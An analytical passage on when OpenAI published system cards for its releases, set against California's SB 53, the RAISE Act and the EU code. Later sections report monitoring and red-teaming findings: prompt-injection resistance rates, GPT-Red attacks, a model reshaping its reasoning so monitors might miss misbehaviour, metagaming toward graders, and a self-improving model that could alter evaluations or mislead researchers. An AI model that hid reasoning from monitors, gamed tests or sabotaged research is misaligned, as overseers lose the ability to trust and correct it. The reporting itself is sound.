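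- its assessments of catastrophic risk
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- the other steps it took under its own safety framework

A system card that contains this information counts as the report, so OpenAI must publish the relevant parts of the card on time. It can redact trade secrets or details that would endanger public safety, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must keep the unredacted version for five years.

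The law defines "deploy" as making a model "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A release to a single customer is enough, and there is no exception for paid, limited or experimental releases. For models that the law covers, OpenAI therefore cannot apply the rule that Mowshowitz reported in 2025, under which a release to Pro users alone did not oblige it to publish anything.

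The one exception is giving a third party access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model, which does not count as deployment. A developer can therefore let red teamers or an organisation like METR test a model for weeks before any report is due. The exception depends on why people have access, so a company could not rely on it merely by calling a public release a preview or an experiment.

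A large developer that fails to publish a compliant report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The penalty clause leaves unclear whether a report that is 23 days late counts as one violation or several. If it counts as one, the maximum penalty equals a month's fees from 5,000 Pro subscribers, a small sum for OpenAI, although a lawsuit over a missing safety report might damage the company in other ways.

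The same penalty applies if a large developer fails to follow its own safety framework. OpenAI has designated the *Frontier Governance Framework*, not the Preparedness Framework, as the one the law covers. Its statement about publishing details "when a model launches" therefore has legal force in California. It is not clear that OpenAI's older promise about "major deployments" does. California also prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

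### New York's RAISE Act

New York was still considering its own law, the RAISE Act, when California enacted SB 53. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so it could not have governed deep research or any other OpenAI release up to November 2026. SB 53 already requires companies to publish a safety report by launch day for the models it covers. New York could set an earlier deadline only by requiring publication before launch, although a second state's law could still add penalties or cover other models.

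### Deep research under the newer rules

If OpenAI repeated the deep research launch with all these rules except New York's in force, it would be selling the product to Pro subscribers first, using a model that no customer had been able to try before, and publishing the system card 23 days later.

| Rule | Would the launch comply? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Second Preparedness Framework | Yes | Very little, since even a "major" deployment has no publication date |
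| OpenAI's April 2025 promise | Unclear | Whether "with each release" has its ordinary meaning or the one OpenAI's examples imply |
| European code | Possibly | Whether the AI Office received its own report in time |
| SB 53 | Probably not | How much computing power went into the model, and whether OpenAI published a shorter report at launch |
| *Frontier Governance Framework* | Probably not | Whether a brief launch-day statement would count as "other reporting" |

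Under the European code, OpenAI could have met the deadline by giving the AI Office a full report before the launch, even if it published the card later. The relevant date would also change to 5 February, when Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area got access, 20 days before the card. If OpenAI had sent the AI Office nothing until 25 February, it would have been late unless it qualified for extra time.

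The largest uncertainty under SB 53 is whether the law would cover the model at all. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. OpenAI does not appear to have published a figure for o3 or for the version in deep research, so an outsider cannot say with confidence whether either exceeds that threshold. Coverage is more likely because the total includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The work that turned an earlier model into o3 would therefore count, as would the extra training for web research.

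California may change its definition of which models are covered. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update it. Among other factors, the department must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. A definition that outsiders could check would help, because the public may currently be unable to tell whether a missing report is a violation or the model was too small to need one.

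If the model was large enough, most of the remaining arguments favour the critics. People paid $200 a month to use deep research for their own work, and evaluation was at most a secondary purpose, though OpenAI could have pointed out that it was still testing the product and learning from the limited release. OpenAI could hardly have called the model an unmodified version of an existing one, because it had not released any version of the full-size o3.

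It would be harder to decide today whether a similar product needed its own report. Under the current rules, if OpenAI had launched o3 with a card and then built deep research on top of it, a new report would have been due only if the model inside was "substantially modified". The California Legislature left developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide this. OpenAI does not define the phrase in its framework, where the nearest passage is about updating reports for the European regulator. A company could therefore add browsing, or access to a user's files, to a model it had already documented and argue that the model itself had barely changed. Subscribers would face new risks, such as hostile web pages, without necessarily getting a new report.

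OpenAI could also have complied with SB 53 by publishing a shorter report on launch day and the full 35-page card on 25 February. The launch post and the statement of 3 February would not have been enough, because the post gave no results from the risk assessments, and the statement came a day late and did not mention outside evaluators. A few more paragraphs, published on launch day, might have satisfied the law.

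Such a report could still have left out much of what an ordinary subscriber needed. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes committed by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping human control. So OpenAI would have had to summarise its findings on biological threats and probably on hacking. It would not have had to publish its tests on hostile web pages, personal data or invented facts, at launch or later.

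## Launch dates and card dates from April 2025 to November 2026

After April 2025, OpenAI usually published a system card on the day a new model or product reached its first customers. In June 2026, it published the card for GPT-5.6 13 days before the general public could use the model. The clearest exception is an October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI documented 24 days late. Some model versions still had no card of their own, and OpenAI's employees were still using new models before any card existed.

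### The dates compared

The last column gives a later stage of access where there is a firm date or a reported timetable for one.

| Release | First access outside OpenAI | System card | Publication gap | Wider access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 days | |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 0 days | |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 days | |
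| Update to ChatGPT's default model | 3 October 2025 | 27 October 2025 (addendum) | 24 days | |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 0 days | |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June 2026, selected partners | 26 June 2026 | 0 days | 9 July, general release |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026, a limited set of organisations | 3 September 2026 | 0 days | Paid ChatGPT plans, within days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026, Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users and API developers | 17 November 2026 | 0 days | Ordinary chat on paid plans, by 24 November |

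Seven of the eight gaps are zero, so same-day publication was the norm for these releases. OpenAI had already published the cards for Operator, o3-mini and GPT-4.5 on launch day in early 2025, so the late cards for GPT-4o and deep research look more like exceptions to an existing habit than the result of a policy it later dropped. California's publication deadline cannot explain the same-day cards of 2025, because the law only took effect in January 2026.

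The table leaves out o3-pro, the coding agent Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-Live and the API version of deep research, any of which could have had a late card. OpenAI (2025) wrote an addendum to the o3 card for Codex, but that alone doesn't show when OpenAI published it. The table also omits GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, whose cards OpenAI dated 5 March and 23 April 2026. Those are probably the launch dates or close to them, but a card's date alone doesn't prove when customers got access.

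ChatGPT agent is the most useful comparison with deep research because it included deep research and could also read a customer's files through services such as Google Drive. OpenAI still had a long system card ready on launch day, which suggests that a complicated product does not need weeks of writing after launch. The card included results on data theft, which OpenAI's tests of deep research against hostile web pages had not covered.

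In tests with the visual browser, ChatGPT agent resisted 78% of attempts to extract information already in the conversation and 67% of attacks that required it to fetch the sensitive information first. The version of Operator that ran on o3 had scored 80% and 75%. OpenAI pointed out that the figures described the model alone, without the product's monitors, filters and requests for confirmation. Even so, a customer deciding whether to connect a Google Drive could see on launch day that the new agent was somewhat more vulnerable to these attacks than Operator.

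### The late addendum of October 2025

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to better recognise and support people in distress. More than 170 mental health experts helped with the work. OpenAI published the test results 24 days later, on 27 October, in *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The delay was one day longer than the one for the deep research system card. OpenAI reported that the update led to 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its desired behaviour.

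This delay was less worrying than the one for deep research in an important way. By OpenAI's own tests, the new version handled distress much better than the 15 August version it replaced. Holding the update back until the addendum was ready would have left vulnerable people with the worse model for another three weeks.

OpenAI could have released the update and the figures together. It could not call this a limited release, because the update went into ChatGPT's default model. The rule that Mowshowitz reported in February 2025 would have helped a critic little, because it applied to new models and OpenAI could say this was an old one with better training. Clinicians and parents had good reason to want the figures early, because they also showed how the August version had performed.

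OpenAI seems to have become more careful about documenting updates. For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT, it issued a separate safety document that refers to "this launch" and includes its first dedicated tests for users under 18. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card dated 7 October, covers an update to two smaller models in the GPT-6 family.

The Polish technology site Geekweek reports in *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* that the version of GPT-6 introduced in October went to all 1.2 billion ChatGPT users. Such a release has no limited stage during which OpenAI could delay the card.

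The next update, GPT-6.2, had a narrower release. iXBT's *OpenAI переводит ChatGPT на GPT-6.2, но пока не для всех* (2026) says that it reached ordinary ChatGPT conversations on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, with no date for the Free plan or the low-cost Go plan. OpenAI reported safety figures for this version, including 91 to 94% compliance with its rules for conversations with teenagers, up from 77 to 80% for GPT-6. Geekweek also reports some worse results, such as a slight increase in unnecessary refusals, and quotes OpenAI as rating the version Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities.

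### GPT-5.6 and the card that preceded public access

OpenAI handled GPT-5.6 almost exactly as critics had wanted it to handle deep research. On 26 June 2026, it gave a small group of partners access to the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, and published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) the same day. The US government had asked for the limited preview, and OpenAI told the government who was taking part. OpenAI planned a general release in the coming weeks and promised an updated card with it. It published that card, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), on 9 July, when the models became generally available.

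OpenAI published a card for the preview, although the audience was much more limited than for deep research. OpenAI chose the preview partners itself, while anybody with $200 could have bought deep research in its first 23 days. The rule Mowshowitz reported would not have required a card for the preview. California's law may have required one by then, although OpenAI said it would keep testing during the preview and could perhaps have relied on the law's exception for evaluation.

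In the preview card, OpenAI rated all three models High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk. It said Sol and Terra could find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits, but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target without human help. In coding tasks, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user asked for, although this remained rare. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request.

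People outside the company used this information before the general release. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article written during the preview, highlighted a finding about the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer. Monitors read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, so a model that can reshape it on request might be able to hide them. In one comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol reshaped its reasoning on request 1.3% of the time, which is a low rate but about three times GPT-5.5's 0.4%.

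The same article reported METR's estimates of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted the model's shortcuts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

The two editions of the card show that when the limited release began, OpenAI already knew most of what it would later publish. Both give the same risk ratings and the same scores for health questions and for resistance to hostile instructions hidden in search results and other tool outputs. On the resistance test, Sol scored 0.910 out of 1 and the smallest model, Luna, scored 0.897, while GPT-5.4 had scored 0.697.

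The most prominent addition in July concerned cybersecurity. OpenAI said Sol's safeguards now blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. It admitted that they would sometimes block innocent users, who could retry the request on a less capable model. The extra caution may reflect what OpenAI learned during the preview, which would be a fair example of iterative deployment working as intended. Adding this information later did not require delaying the first edition.

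OpenAI followed the same sequence for GPT-6 Astra, but faster. It published the card on 3 September 2026, when a limited set of organisations got the model, and The Next Web (2026) reported that users on paid ChatGPT plans would follow within days. Two months later, OpenAI chose the first users more strictly for GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* says that OpenAI released it on 5 November to a small group of vetted customers and planned to widen access over the following weeks. OpenAI announced the rating that day, but a rating gives customers much less information than a card, as deep research customers had found. The table omits the release because the rating does not establish when a card appeared.

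### Pro versions and missing cards

OpenAI uses "Pro" for a subscription plan and for versions of its models. The GPT-5 card described the Pro version as the GPT-5 reasoning model with a setting that uses "parallel test time compute", which lets the model spend more computing power on a question by pursuing several lines of reasoning at once. The card focused on the two main GPT-5 models and put evaluations of other models in an appendix.

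This became a dispute with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covered the Thinking version, but critics complained in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 Pro had no card. They objected that customers could buy a stronger version of the model than the one OpenAI had documented.

OpenAI argues that results for the base model are strong proxies for the Pro version. This is convincing for some risks. If the two share the same underlying model and safety training, they will probably refuse similar requests, and repeating every test on a slow and expensive setting might add little.

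It is weaker for dangerous capabilities, because a Pro version is meant to solve problems that the ordinary version cannot. A setting that explores several approaches and picks the best could raise the success rate, much as repeated attempts did in OpenAI's hacking tests. Some Preparedness tests already give the base model many attempts, so those scores may capture part of the difference, but a test that grades only one answer would miss it.

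OpenAI appears to have accepted some of this by April 2026. According to 4o4-ai, a website that summarised the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Pro separately in certain cases, depending on whether the extra computing power changed the risk. This is a sensible compromise if OpenAI explains how it chose the cases, because readers can then disagree with a particular choice instead of guessing whether anyone considered the Pro version.

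The table measures only how late a card was, and a missing card is a different failing. Customers had the deep research results after 23 days, but GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025 without a card, has no publication gap to count. GPT-5.4 Pro falls between these cases because customers could learn quite a lot from the Thinking card, but not what the additional computing power made possible. The same problem came up again in September 2026, when OpenAI offered a separate Astra Pro to paying customers. A company judged only by its publication gaps could improve its record by not writing cards for awkward releases.

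### Cards that changed after publication

OpenAI revised several of its 2026 cards, in one case before the launch day was over.

| Card | First published | Revised | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 March | 24 April | Updated the section on monitoring the model's reasoning |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 24 April | Added a section on API safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 3 August | Added tests against an automated attacker |
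| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 9, 22 and 29 September | Clarified the alignment tests, corrected health scores and added other models and a new product |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 17 November | Changed wording on AI self-improvement |

The GPT-5.5 revision that NeuronFeed reported is the least troubling. The new section concerned the API, so OpenAI was probably documenting the model's release to developers as it happened. The first ChatGPT users already had a card, and developers waited at most a day for the API section.

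OpenAI published the other changes after people had been using the models for some time. The GPT-5.6 addition came 25 days after general release. It described GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models by finding new ways to slip them malicious instructions. OpenAI used it against GPT-5.6 in two situations, one where a user tried to override the developer's instructions and one where the attack came from third-party content that the model read while working. The older tests had become easy for GPT-5.6, which scored at or near 1.0 on one of them, so readers could learn something from the harder tests that they could not have learned from the July edition.

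OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins with a log of six changes, some of which affect how much a reader should trust the results. On 9 September, OpenAI explained which of its alignment tests, which check whether the model does what its developers and users intend, it had built after training the model. If a model has practised on something close to the test, a good score is weaker evidence that it will behave well elsewhere. OpenAI also added a warning that a lack of observed failures did not prove Astra reliable across settings.

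On the same day, OpenAI rewrote a section on "metagaming", its term for when a model focuses on how its work will be graded or monitored instead of on the task. OpenAI clarified that it could measure only the reasoning Astra wrote down. It also separated cases where the model just thought about its graders from cases where it acted on those thoughts in a way that would undermine the test. It removed a chart comparing models, saying it wanted to reduce confusion, and added examples.

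On 22 September, 19 days after the launch, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had set up the original evaluations wrongly. If the rollout kept to the timetable The Next Web reported, paid subscribers had been using Astra for most of that time. Anyone who checked the card in early September to decide whether to rely on the model for health information saw the wrong scores.

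OpenAI found the mistake after publication, and a card held back for three weeks might have contained the same mistake, so none of this is a reason to delay publishing cards. The important point is that OpenAI acknowledged the correction and dated it, whereas it had removed a sentence from the deep research card without telling readers. The GPT-5.4 card is between the two, because a note at the top of the revised section gives the date of the update but not what changed.

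The log also lists two cases in which OpenAI covered something new by adding an appendix to an existing card. The first, on 22 September, covered the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna. The second, on 29 September, covered "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. Dots present the same documentation problem as deep research did, since each is a product built around a model and has its own risks. An appendix is a reasonable solution, but customers have to know to look for one product's safety information at the back of a document named after another.

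OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a change log too. One edit concerned AI self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI systems. In a review of *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* four days after the launch, Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had changed the wording on launch day. He paraphrased the change as a move from "this is coming" to "this might someday happen", and thought the two were close enough. OpenAI made the edit after it had started selling access to the models to subscribers and developers, but before it extended GPT-6.2 to ordinary ChatGPT conversations. A change of a few words can still matter to someone quoting OpenAI's forecast, so it helps to know which edition a quotation comes from.

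### Internal use before release

The table counts from the first access outside the company, but by then OpenAI's own staff may have been working with a model for weeks. In the Astra card, OpenAI says that after its 7 August 2026 finding about the model's cybersecurity capabilities, it strengthened its security controls and paused any work with Astra that did not comply. Work with the model was therefore evidently under way inside the company nearly four weeks before the card came out.

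Under the new controls OpenAI described, it encrypted saved copies of the model, restricted access to them, and monitored all use of Astra with tools. The monitoring system could summon people to stop a task. Before employees could use Astra models as coding agents, the models had to pass an alignment evaluation and go through a period of restricted use. This was in effect a staged internal rollout with a separate approval before each stage, and the public learned how it worked when the external release began.

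OpenAI also deployed GPT-6.2 internally, as a section of the system card describes. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that, before letting more employees use the model in Codex, OpenAI evaluated its behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors models and can stop them. OpenAI said in its launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that many employees used Sol as their default model for technical and other work.

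The table dates GPT-6.2 to 17 November, when OpenAI released it to customers, but a few outsiders had also tested it earlier. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers complained of unproductive loops, confusing answers and tasks the models marked as finished too soon. OpenAI thought some of these reviewers had missed last-minute improvements.

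For some dangers, internal use matters more than external use. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first released model that OpenAI rated High for AI self-improvement. In a description Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says such a model could do harm in a research laboratory. It might alter evaluation results, produce unsuitable training data, introduce a vulnerability into research software or mislead researchers about an experiment. The work could look ordinary, pass human review and then compromise the safety measures for later models. An employee with access to OpenAI's research systems gives a model far more opportunity to do this than a subscriber does.

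OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the first such model it had deployed externally, which leaves open whether an unreleased model reached the same level earlier.

Whether GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 met critics' demand for a card "before any deployment" depends on which deployment the critics mean. Both models met it if the phrase means deployment to customers. If internal use also counts, as it does in OpenAI's second Preparedness Framework, a card published on launch day is late when employees have already been using the model, so neither model met the standard.

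A deadline tied to the first customer would not have warned Hugging Face about the unreleased model that broke into its systems, which is one reason to require a card before internal use. But a card written that early could not include what OpenAI learns from internal use, some of which is valuable. The company based Astra's external monitoring on its internal system, and compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, where Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Meeting the stricter standard would take at least two documents, a short one before employees get a model and a fuller one before customers do.
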